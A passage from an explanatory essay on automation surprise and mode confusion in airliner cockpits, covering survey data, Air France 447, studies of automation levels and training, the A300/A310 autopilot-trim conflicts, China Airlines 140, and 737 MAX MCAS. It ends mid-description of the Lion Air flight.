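Understanding a mode helps only if the pilot notices that it is active. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes in a typical airliner. The display briefly draws a green box around a new mode, but Boeing research he cited found that pilots missed 30 to 40% of these highlighted changes. He did not report how many pilots Boeing had tested or what counted as detection, so the figure is only a rough guide.

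He also described a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers changed the vertical mode without a command from the pilot. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path, although the display had shown each change normally.

Pilots can look straight at a display and still miss what has changed. When Sarter and Woods cut off the radio signal that guided the descent, the glideslope indication and the steering bars disappeared from the main attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delays precisely, but they thought removing a symbol was a poor way to draw attention to a fault. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) cites several later studies of "looking-but-not-seeing", including one by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens that tracked pilots' eye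 movements.

The same thing happens on real flights. In December 2007 a Boeing 737-700 was turning onto an assigned heading when it hit the wake of an aircraft ahead. The turbulence switched the aircraft out of heading mode and into one that did not follow the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them. By then they were about 70 degrees off course, according to the captain's report, which Rosenkrans quoted.

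### How often surprises happen

The best estimate of frequency comes from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. De Boer and Hurts used it in *Automation surprise* to estimate that a pilot has about three automation surprises a year and that few have serious consequences. Using the same survey, De Boer and Dekker reported that 90% of the surprises did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, such as a deviation from the planned path, and that only one damaged an aircraft. On those figures, a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

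The pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year comes to roughly one in every 110 flights, or about 9,000 per million flights. IATA's worldwide accident rate for 2025 was 1.32 per million flights. Even if every accident began with an automation surprise, thousands of surprises would end safely for each one that led to an accident. The comparison is crude, because Dutch airlines are not typical of the world's, and the pilots volunteered and relied on memory.

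Avi-Go's short news item *Automation Surprise* gives a similar figure of two mode confusions per pilot per year, from a survey of 145 pilots.

Some surprises may also be easy to forget. Landman (2017) separates surprise from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or intense. An event that develops slowly, like the loss of speed near Renmark, can surprise a crew without startling them.

Official reports probably miss many cases too. According to Gawron (2019) in *Automation in Aviation*, an FAA team found in 1996 that lack of mode awareness was a factor in only 6% of the accident and incident reports it examined. The team had expected more and suspected that unnoticed confusion was going unreported.

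### Why a share of accidents is not a risk

The FAA and the aviation industry returned to the subject in the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group, which included Sarter and Woods, reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary reports. It also had data from trained observers on 9,155 normal flights.

Its main text reports that investigators cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents, which would be about seven. That figure is uncertain because an appendix reports only two such errors, possibly because it counts kinds of error rather than accidents. The group found none in the major incidents, but warned that investigators may lack the data to detect them.

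Even if the 27% figure were reliable, it would not show how dangerous these errors are. The group had selected accidents that involved managing the flight path, so the figure doesn't apply to accidents in general. Judging the danger would also require knowing how often crews make the same errors on flights that end safely.

Suppose mode selection errors did play a part in 27% of all accidents. To tell whether they raised the risk, we would also need to know how often crews make them on all flights. If crews made them on 27% of flights, the errors would be no more common in accidents than elsewhere, so there would be no sign that they raised the risk. If crews made them on only 1% of flights, a flight with such an error would be about 37 times as likely to end in an accident as one without.

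Figures for "automation involvement" also don't show that automation caused an accident. The FAA estimates that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, according to the US Transportation Department inspector general's report *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, so it will be on during many accidents that it did nothing to cause.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group could compare accidents with normal flights for some factors, but even that comparison can mislead. Observers recorded aircraft malfunctions as a threat on 20% of normal flights, while investigators named them as a factor in 15% of the accidents. The accident figure is probably lower because observers included faults the crew dealt with easily, while investigators named only those that mattered to the accident.

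Voluntary reports can also reflect a temporary problem. Almost 60% of those the group reviewed involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route. The monthly count of these cases showed a peak starting around October 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth were introducing new departure routes. The count fell at about the time the airports withdrew those routes.

Even a single report can give warning of an accident. Gawron lists two near-misses before the crash of Air Inter 148 in which A320 crews made the mistake that probably led to it. In July 1988 a crew approaching Gatwick intended a three-degree descent but had the aircraft in vertical speed mode, and almost landed three miles short of the runway. In June 1990 a pilot at San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and caught the error only after the aircraft had gone well below its intended path.

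### Complacency or ordinary sense-making?

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two models of automation surprise, one from each of the schools of thought that Dekker later described. In the first, by Parasuraman and Manzey, people trust automation too much and check it too little when it keeps working well. The model compares how they divided their attention with how they should have divided it, and the remedy is to make them more resistant to complacency.

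The other model, by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, is based on how people normally make sense of events. Pilots interpret what they see in the light of what they already think is happening, and are surprised when the two no longer fit. The cockpit may be giving them ambiguous or conflicting information, so the remedy is to practise handling such situations. Gaps in pilots' knowledge matter in this model too, mainly gaps about what the automation will do in the circumstances of the flight.

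De Boer and Dekker argued that the models make different predictions about whether a surprise reduces trust, who notices it, and what causes it. They found that the sense-making model did better on all three, though the evidence is uneven.

The result on trust is the most persuasive. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, even one contradictory experience may reduce trust considerably, but 106 of the 180 pilots who described a surprise said their trust had not changed. Only 17 reported a drop above the midpoint of the scale. The pilots rated their own trust after the event, which De Boer and Dekker acknowledged as a limitation.

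Asking pilots who noticed a surprise is a poor test of whether they can revise their understanding without outside help. In the survey, 89% of pilots said they had discovered the surprise themselves, 7% credited an alert and 5% a colleague, which De Boer and Dekker took as evidence that pilots can. But the survey had asked about the last time the pilot exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favours events the pilot noticed unaided. Airliners also have two pilots, so if both were surprised and memory were reliable, "I noticed" and "my colleague noticed" should be about equally common. De Boer and Dekker also raised the possibility that people remember such events in ways that protect their self-esteem.

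Pilots most often blamed a system malfunction, which they named in 63% of the surprises. De Boer and Dekker reinterpreted these answers as failures to understand the system, because certified aircraft systems are so reliable. Their data give this some support. So many pilots blamed a malfunction, and so many reported unchanged trust, that at least a fifth must have done both, which would be odd if they thought the equipment was really broken. Even so, some of the malfunctions may have been real.

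The paper also seems to understate how often pilots blamed too much trust. Its 12% figure is 38 mentions out of all 315 causes named. As a share of the 180 surprises, the basis used for the 63%, it is 21%. Pilots cited a lack of knowledge about aircraft systems in 19%. If that is also a share of the 180 surprises, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, which weakens the case against the complacency model.

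Automation can surprise pilots even when they understand it. One Dutch pilot described how an aircraft already on an approach can turn back towards the start of it when the crew programs a new one. The pilot knew exactly why this happens but was still briefly surprised. However, the results from Mauro and colleagues are hard to explain by ambiguity alone. Their pilots knew that something unexpected had happened and were under no pressure to fly the aircraft, yet most could not explain the runway change or the missed altitude restrictions. Training has to deal with both gaps in knowledge and surprise that occurs without them.

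Current training appears to leave pilots to learn much about their automation from experience. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cited a Boeing survey in which 61% of pilots reported repeated difficulty with flight management system tasks during their first six months on a new type. Only 25% said they had been adequately prepared.

In its reviews of observed flights, the group found that crews could call out and cross-check modes correctly and still become confused. Crews who avoided confusion had worked out what the aircraft would do next and briefed each other in more detail than the rules required, which suggests that better preparation might include both practices. Several airlines told the group that they had put too much emphasis on mode awareness and too little on the flight path itself.

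Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its targets are, and what it will do when it reaches them or fails to. The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 did not know the source of the autothrottle's data.

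## When the automation hands back control

On Turkish Airlines 1951, the autothrottle kept working with a false height reading. Engineers can prevent this by designing an automatic system to compare its inputs and switch off when they disagree. Someone who has been watching rather than flying must then take over immediately. The fault may also set off several alarms together, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and change how the aircraft responds to the controls.

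The Airbus A330 measures its airspeed through three separate channels, and the flight control computers normally use the middle value. If one value differs too much from the other two, the computers discard it and use the average of the remaining two. If those two then diverge, the computers reject both and change the control law, the set of rules that turns movements of the pilot's stick into movements of the control surfaces. A separate check triggers the same change if the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in one second.

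A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Normal law limits that angle, so the pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft. After a loss of airspeed data, normal law is replaced by a version of alternate law that lacks this limit, though a stall warning still works. Sideways movements of the stick also act directly on the control surfaces instead of commanding a rate of roll, so the aircraft handles differently just as the pilot takes over.

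### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took nearly two years to find the wreckage and the flight recorders. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority.

The captain went on a rest break eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying, in the right seat, had 807 hours on the A330 and its sister type, and his colleague in the left seat had 4,479. They were crossing a belt of tropical storms at 35,000 feet and had just turned slightly left, probably to avoid the weather on their radar.

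Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that sense airspeed through air pressure. These crystals bounce off the outside of a probe but can collect inside it faster than the heater melts them. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

At ten past two the autopilot disconnected with an alarm, the autothrust (Airbus's name for the autothrottle) disconnected soon after, and the control law changed. The aircraft rolled about 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying took the controls and countered the roll with large sideways movements of the stick, but also pulled it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. In the BEA's simulation with the stick left alone, the aircraft rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

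Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds. He then noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. Over the next minute the stabilizer trim moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up and stayed there. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

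When the captain returned, just over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute. Its nose was still above the horizon, but the aircraft was falling so steeply that its angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees. None of the three pilots ever mentioned a stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

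### What each pilot could see and hear

The two copilots did not have the same information. The recorder stored the speeds shown on the left display and the standby instrument, but not the speed shown on the right display, so investigators had to reconstruct part of what the pilot flying saw.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Speed on the left display | Speed on the right display (pilot flying) | Stall warning |
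|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 seconds | Wrong after about 3 seconds | Wrong for at least part of the time | Two short bursts |
| 31 to 46 seconds | Correct, at first 223 knots | Only partly known | Silent |
| 46 seconds to about 1 minute | Correct | Wrong | Continuous |
| About 1 minute to 1 minute 40 seconds | Correct until the last few seconds | Correct until the last few seconds, at first 185 knots | Continuous |
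| After 1 minute 40 seconds | Valid only at times | Valid only at times | Stopped, then came and went |

The left-hand copilot had a correct speed again after half a minute. But he had also switched the right display to another data source, apparently to help his colleague. The BEA found that he had unintentionally prolonged the loss of correct speed on that display, because the original source was about to recover.

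No display showed the angle of attack. The pilots had to infer it from speed, pitch and descent rate just when they doubted their instruments. Neither pilot could easily see the other's sidestick move, so the copilot in the left seat could watch the aircraft climb without knowing how hard his colleague was pulling back.

The central warning screen did not help much. The check that changed the control law was designed to detect events such as several pitot probes icing up, yet the crew received no message that the airspeed was unreliable. They had to infer this from a changing list of disconnected systems and lost protections. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, so the crew may have thought that flying too fast was the main danger. The pilot flying later said he had the impression that they "have speed". He also reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

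An altitude alert, which sounds when an aircraft leaves its selected altitude, also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The BEA could not rule out that the crew failed to identify the stall warning amid the noise.

The stall warning then became misleading. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the A330's computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms when there is too little airflow to move the sensors properly. But an aircraft falling with its nose high can also register such low speeds, as this one did. The warning stopped as the captain came back, even though the stall was getting worse.

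About two minutes after the disconnection, the pilot flying pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid, and the warning started again. A crew might easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem, although the BEA linked two of the warning's ten restarts in the last three minutes to nose-up inputs.

The flight director probably misled the pilot flying as well. Its steering bars disappeared when the measured airspeeds differed and returned whenever two of them matched. They came back in vertical speed mode, at first with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute and later 1,400. Neither pilot had selected this mode or called it out. When the continuous stall warning began, the bars indicated that the nose should be slightly higher. The BEA thought the bars likely influenced the pilot flying, who may have believed that following them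 would return the aircraft to cruise altitude. If so, mode confusion contributed to the accident.

### Earlier crews who lost their airspeed

The BEA also examined 13 earlier events in which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and in 12 cases the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight. The longest continuous loss of valid airspeed readings was 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Nine crews received a stall warning.

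All 13 aircraft remained within their safe limits of speed and altitude. Altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents. Five crews descended on purpose after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. All the crews later regained the use of the autopilot and autothrust.

Most of these crews survived by keeping a normal cruise attitude or descending, not by understanding the failure better or following the procedure. Four crews did not identify the airspeed as unreliable, and two of those thought the angle-of-attack readings were inconsistent. The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had carried out the steps pilots are supposed to memorize, which include switching off the flight directors and setting a standard pitch and thrust.

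These flights suggest that the crew of flight 447 could have kept flying without a correct diagnosis by holding the aircraft roughly level until the probes cleared. But the 13 flights are not a random sample. The BEA left out several known events for lack of information, and nobody knows how many other crews lost their airspeed readings without an investigator hearing of it.

An event outside this group more closely resembled the accident. In November 2003, at least two probes iced up on a TAM A330 at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees above the horizon and the stall warning sounded several times. Each time, the crew pushed the nose firmly down, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The first pull on flight 447 was not unique, but the TAM crew responded to the stall warning.

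### The prosecution of Air France and Airbus

The earlier events also raised questions about whether Air France and Airbus had done enough about a known hazard. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused Air France of failing to train pilots for iced probes, and Airbus of failing to warn airlines urgently or ensure suitable training. An earlier AP investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with that type of probe since at least 2002.

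A Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in April 2023. It found some acts of "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

The appeal court called Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. The BEA, which does not assign blame, had listed the crew's control inputs and failure to recognise the stall among the causes.

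Air France and Airbus said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, and Airbus (2026) pointed out that the conviction went against the prosecutors' own submissions. The court will not re-examine the facts. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial, as Airways' *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* (2026) explains.

### Startle and manual skill

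Startle is the most obvious explanation for how the pilot flying reacted in the first few seconds. A loud alarm interrupted a quiet night cruise, and he was already worried about the weather. The BEA attributed the force of his first inputs to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice at high altitude and an unfamiliar control law. It inferred this from his words and movements.

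The BEA found it much harder to explain why the pilot kept the nose up. Startle alone is a poor explanation for inputs that continued for minutes. He may have been absorbed in controlling the roll or reading the messages. He may also have been acting, more or less consciously, on an earlier plan, as he had raised the idea of climbing above the cloud several times in the half hour before the disconnection.

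Bainbridge's argument that manual skills fade without use only partly fits this flight. In the previous 30 days, the pilot flying had logged 61 hours but only two take-offs and one landing, and his wide stick movements look like those of someone out of practice. But neither copilot had ever practised much hand flying in the thin air at cruise altitude. At Mach 0.8, an A330 has a margin of only about 1.5 degrees between its normal angle of attack and the one that triggers the stall warning. The copilots had practised approaches to a stall at around 10,000 feet, where they could not learn how small the margin is at cruise.

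Experiments also suggest that pilots retain their handling skills better than their ability to work out what is happening. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand flying were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The crew of flight 447 struggled with both kinds of task, so more hand-flying practice might have reduced the first overcorrection without helping them recognise the stall.

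### Reduced monitoring and poor information

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested for complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a computer simulation tracked a target by hand, managed fuel and supervised an automatic system that monitored gauges. They had to catch the faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. When the gauges were their only task, they caught nearly all the faults in either case.

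So the volunteers could detect the faults, but they did so much less often when they had other work and the automation behaved consistently. Similarly, the meta-analysis *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers using automation were less aware of their situation than manual drivers if they were also doing something unrelated to driving. For partial automation, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies as mixed on both workload and how often drivers look away from the road.

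Complacency of this kind better explains the Eastern Airlines crash near Miami, where nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged. On flight 447, an alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying took over almost at once. Monitoring became a problem afterwards, when the copilot in the left seat saw the climb and corrected his colleague, but then turned his attention back to identifying the failure.

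Poor diagnostic information explains more of what happened after the first half minute. The crew had no message naming the problem, their steering bars came back in a mode they had not chosen, and the stall warning eventually stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. But this does not explain everything, because the earlier crews also lost their airspeed readings, got little help from their displays, and landed safely. Those crews seldom pitched up far enough to depend on the stall warning. Once the pilot flying had put the aircraft into a steep climb, this crew needed good information much more urgently.

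The BEA compared 17 similar earlier events and found that crews noticed the stall warning but often considered it inconsistent with the situation. A pilot who believes normal law is still active has reason to doubt the warning, because the aircraft should not stall under normal law. On Air France 447, the left-hand copilot had read out the change to alternate law, but the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant.

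### Does more automation make failures worse?

A wider question is whether automating more of a task makes it harder for the operator to take over when the automation fails. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes on later stages of this work or does more within a stage. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation.

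The researchers ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated how consistently performance rose or fell with that rank. The measure, Kendall's tau, runs from -1, when performance falls at every step, to 1, when it rises at every step. During routine operation the average was 0.51, so more automation usually meant better performance. When the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, the average was -0.34. Situation awareness, people's grasp of what was happening, also tended to decline with more automation, with an average of -0.29.

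The more of a task is automated, the worse operators tend to perform when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The harm seemed most likely when designers moved from automation that analyses information to automation that chooses what to do.

The evidence on breakdowns is weaker than that on routine work, and only nine of the experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown. As automation increased, performance worsened in five of them, showed practically no relationship in three, and improved in one. Tau measures the consistency of a trend, not its size, so -0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34%.

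Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the predicted trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant control room and did not find it. Their doubts predated this experiment. Their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", list a series of control-room studies going back to 1997.

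Jamieson and Skraaning's broader objection is that simple and complex systems differ in kind. In a reply to another critic, they argued that a complex plant's behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts and is essentially unpredictable. They therefore preferred to build up knowledge from realistic settings rather than use general laws to deduce how operators will perform. If they are right, this also limits how far computer models of operators can rely on laboratory results.

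In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues argued that the experiment had not tested the effect properly, and that weaknesses in the simulation, measures and results limited what Jamieson and Skraaning could conclude. Others have since criticised the study's methods too. A null result is hard to interpret in this kind of research because full-scale simulators and expert operators are scarce, and a small study can miss a real effect. But the critics' objections do not show that the effect exists in control rooms, which would require experiments with realistic plants and experienced crews.

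Balfe's *Impact of Automation*, another realistic study, found benefits from automation when it compared several levels of it in railway signalling. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. However, a railway can be disrupted without its automation failing. If the system keeps working while trains run late, the operator still has its help during the difficult period.

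The A330 flights show that the degree of automation cannot predict the outcome by itself. The aircraft had similar automation and handed back control for similar reasons, but the crews of the 13 earlier flights kept control and the crew of flight 447 did not. The lumberjack effect may describe an average disadvantage for people who take over from highly automated systems, but it is little help in predicting which crew will fail or in deciding whether designers should change the automation, the displays or the training.

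### Training for surprise

All three pilots on flight 447 had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season. But that exercise took place at low altitude and produced no messages on the warning screen, while the accident happened at high altitude and produced many. The BEA also noted that trainees more or less know which failures to expect, so they cannot learn how startle affects them or disrupts their teamwork.

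*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013) tested whether the predictability of training matters. Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they were already required to practise: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. When the emergencies came in the familiar form used in training, the pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way. When the emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots' responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots had learned the responses but had less practice in recognising when they were needed.

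Landman and colleagues then tried to improve the training. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), ten pilots practised failures in an unpredictable order and in varied circumstances, while another ten practised the same failures predictably. The first group took longer to identify the failures during training but did better in a later surprise test. They were not significantly less surprised than the second group, and their workload was not significantly lower, so the training seems to have improved what they did while surprised. The groups were small, and the test came too soon after the training to show how long the benefit lasts.

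Airlines can also teach a routine for recovering from the surprise. Landman and colleagues (2020) tested one in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*. Its steps were to calm down, observe, outline the problem and then act. Pilots who learned it made better decisions in simulated emergencies, but did worse on the immediate actions some of those emergencies required. On flight 447 the pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, so a routine of this kind would have helped only if he had first held the aircraft level.

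## When the operator and the automation work against each other

On Air France 447 the automation disengaged and the crew had to take over. In another group of accidents it stayed engaged, and the pilots did not realise that their inputs were opposing it.

An airliner's tail has two surfaces that raise and lower the nose. The elevator, a hinged flap at the back, follows the pilot's control column and acts quickly. The stabilizer, the larger surface in front of it, tilts slowly. Tilting it, called stabilizer trim, sets the aircraft's steady nose-up or nose-down tendency, so the pilot does not have to push or pull the column constantly. Automatic systems can also move the stabilizer.

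Suppose a pilot pushes the nose down while the autopilot is in a mode that makes the aircraft climb. The autopilot trims the stabilizer nose-up to oppose the descent. At first the elevator cancels the effect, so the flight path looks roughly right and the main sign of trouble is a heavy column. But the stabilizer is more powerful than the elevator. On the Airbus A300-600, the whole tail surface has about three times the area of the elevator, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) on the A300-600 crash at Nagoya, Japan. Eventually the pilot has no elevator movement left to stop the nose from rising. By then, disconnecting the autopilot is not enough, because the stabilizer stays where the autopilot left it.

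### An illustrative sequence

The same thing can happen in stages if the pilot only partly corrects the trim. The illustrative example below uses three figures from the FAA (2020) for the original Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a Boeing 737 MAX function that trimmed the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming.

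The other figures are invented. The pilot takes five seconds to trim back 1.5 degrees each time, and the elevator can hold the aircraft level until the stabilizer is 5 degrees too far nose-down.

| Automatic input | Stabilizer error after the input | Error after the pilot's correction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5° | 1.0° |
| Second | 3.5° | 2.0° |
| Third | 4.5° | 3.0° |
| Fourth | 5.5° | Too late: the error has passed 5° |

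Each input lasts about nine seconds, so just over a minute after the first one begins, the pilot can no longer hold the aircraft level. A pilot who trimmed back the full 2.5 degrees every time could hold it level indefinitely, but would have little attention left for anything else. On a real aircraft, the limit also changes with speed.

### Three Airbus near-misses

Airbus let pilots of the A300 and A310 override the autopilot's elevator commands by force, as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot. But the autopilot kept trimming the stabilizer while they did so.

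The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes three near-misses in which pilots and automation worked against each other. In March 1985, an A300's autopilot levelled off at a selected altitude, but the crew wanted to keep descending and pushed on the controls against it. The stabilizer moved to its nose-up limit. When the crew later added thrust, the nose rose to 24 degrees before they recovered.

Airbus responded with a modification that disconnected the autopilot if the pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the column. French authorities approved it in 1988. The disconnection did not work in the last stage of an automatic landing or in go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb away.

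At Helsinki in January 1989, an A300 captain accidentally engaged go-around mode by triggering the go-around levers on the thrust levers. He pushed the column forward to keep descending, then disconnected the autopilot. When he later selected go-around thrust, the nose rose past 35 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots. He recovered by turning the manual trim wheel. In January 1991 Airbus added a caution to its operating manual about overriding the autopilot in go-around mode.

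On 11 February 1991, a controller told the crew of an Interflug A310 approaching Moscow to go around. The autopilot raised the nose, and the pilot pushed the column forward to lower it. The stabilizer reached 12 degrees nose-up while the elevator reached 14 degrees nose-down. Then the autopilot switched modes to capture the selected altitude, and in the new mode the pilot's push disconnected the autopilot.

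With the stabilizer far out of position and the engines at high thrust, the nose rose to about 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dived to about 1,400 feet and climbed steeply again. It went through this cycle four times, reaching 11,755 feet on the last. The crew still believed the autopilot was engaged and did not recognise where the stabilizer was. They regained control after reducing thrust in a dive and then accidentally trimming nose-down. All 109 people on board survived, but because the recovery depended on that unintended input, it is poor evidence that another crew would regain control.

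### What changed after Moscow

Airbus extended the autopilot's automatic disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. It announced the modification to airlines in a service bulletin on 24 June 1993, more than two years after the Interflug incident, and classed it as "recommended", not "mandatory". Aeroformation, which trained pilots for Airbus, added a demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around to its simulator course.

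China Airlines, a Taiwanese airline, received the bulletin in July 1993 and judged it not urgent. The work meant sending flight control computers to a workshop in Singapore, so the airline decided to modify each computer when it next needed repair. None needed repair in the ten months between the bulletin and the accident.

China Airlines pilots also received the new training unevenly. The airline had used a report on the Moscow incident to train its crews, but that was before the two pilots of flight 140 joined its A300-600R fleet. The first officer's 1992 simulator record showed the new demonstration as completed, though investigators could not establish how he had done it. The captain trained elsewhere, with an older checklist that did not include the demonstration.

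### China Airlines 140

On the night of 26 April 1994, the first officer was flying flight 140's approach to Nagoya by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever. The lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob, and pilots trigger it by moving their fingers in the same direction as when reducing thrust. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage go-around mode.

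Thirteen seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not determine which pilot, but thought the crew may have wanted the autopilots to return the aircraft to the descent path in land mode. They had probably pressed the land mode button, but on this aircraft that does not cancel go-around mode, so the autopilots started trimming for a climb.

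The first officer kept pushing the column, as the captain instructed. Within 19 seconds the stabilizer had moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of 12.3 degrees. He tried the trim switch on his control wheel, but it does not work while the autopilot is engaged. At about 700 feet he disconnected the autopilots, and then told the captain he still could not push the nose down.

An automatic stall protection function then made the problem worse. It sensed a high angle of attack and increased thrust, which raises the nose of an aircraft with engines under its wings. The captain took over and tried to land, then decided to go around and applied full thrust. The nose rose to almost 53 degrees. The aircraft climbed to about 1,730 feet, stalled, and crashed 100 seconds after the first officer had triggered the lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

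A more noticeable mode annunciation would probably not have saved the crew, because the captain had read the existing one and twice reminded the first officer that go-around mode was still engaged. The crew did not understand how to leave the mode or what would happen if they pushed against the autopilot. The commission suggested that the captain may not have known the autopilots were engaged, or may have expected from his experience on the Boeing 747 that he could override them.

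A warning that the stabilizer was moving might have helped more. Airbus originally designed the A300-600 to sound an alarm when the stabilizer moved, in both manual and automatic flight. The British regulator asked for less frequent alarms during automatic landings, and Airbus removed the alarm completely for flight with the autopilot in command. The crew still had trim indicators and moving trim wheels, but these were on the centre pedestal of a dark cockpit, away from where the pilots were looking.

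The commission listed twelve factors, including the accidental use of the lever, the captain's delay in taking over, the unclear manual, the missing warning and the failure to make the modification mandatory. It thought the modification would have disconnected the autopilots before the stabilizer reached such an extreme position. In August 1994, French authorities ordered airlines to install it within 24 months. The FAA later set a limit of 60 days. The commission warned that the same conflict could still develop below 400 feet, where the new disconnection did not work.

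### Why MCAS opposed the pilot

On the 737 MAX, a conflict could begin with the autopilot off. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat higher and farther forward, which would have made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow. MCAS trimmed the nose down in those conditions so that the column felt heavier as the pilot pulled back. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted.

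MCAS was designed partly to oppose the pilot's pull on the column. The 737 has a switch that can stop automatic trim when the pilot moves the column against the trim, but MCAS bypassed it when the pilot pulled back. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. They could also turn off electric trim altogether with two cutout switches, then move the stabilizer with a hand-turned wheel.

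The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. It also reset each time a pilot used the electric trim and released the switch. If the sensor still gave a high reading after the pilot's correction, MCAS trimmed nose-down again five seconds later.

### The three 737 MAX flights

The first known case was a near-miss on 28 October 2018, when a Lion Air 737 MAX took off for Jakarta with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) gives the recorded data for this flight and the two that crashed. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, a stall warning, ran from takeoff to the end of the flight, and his airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's.

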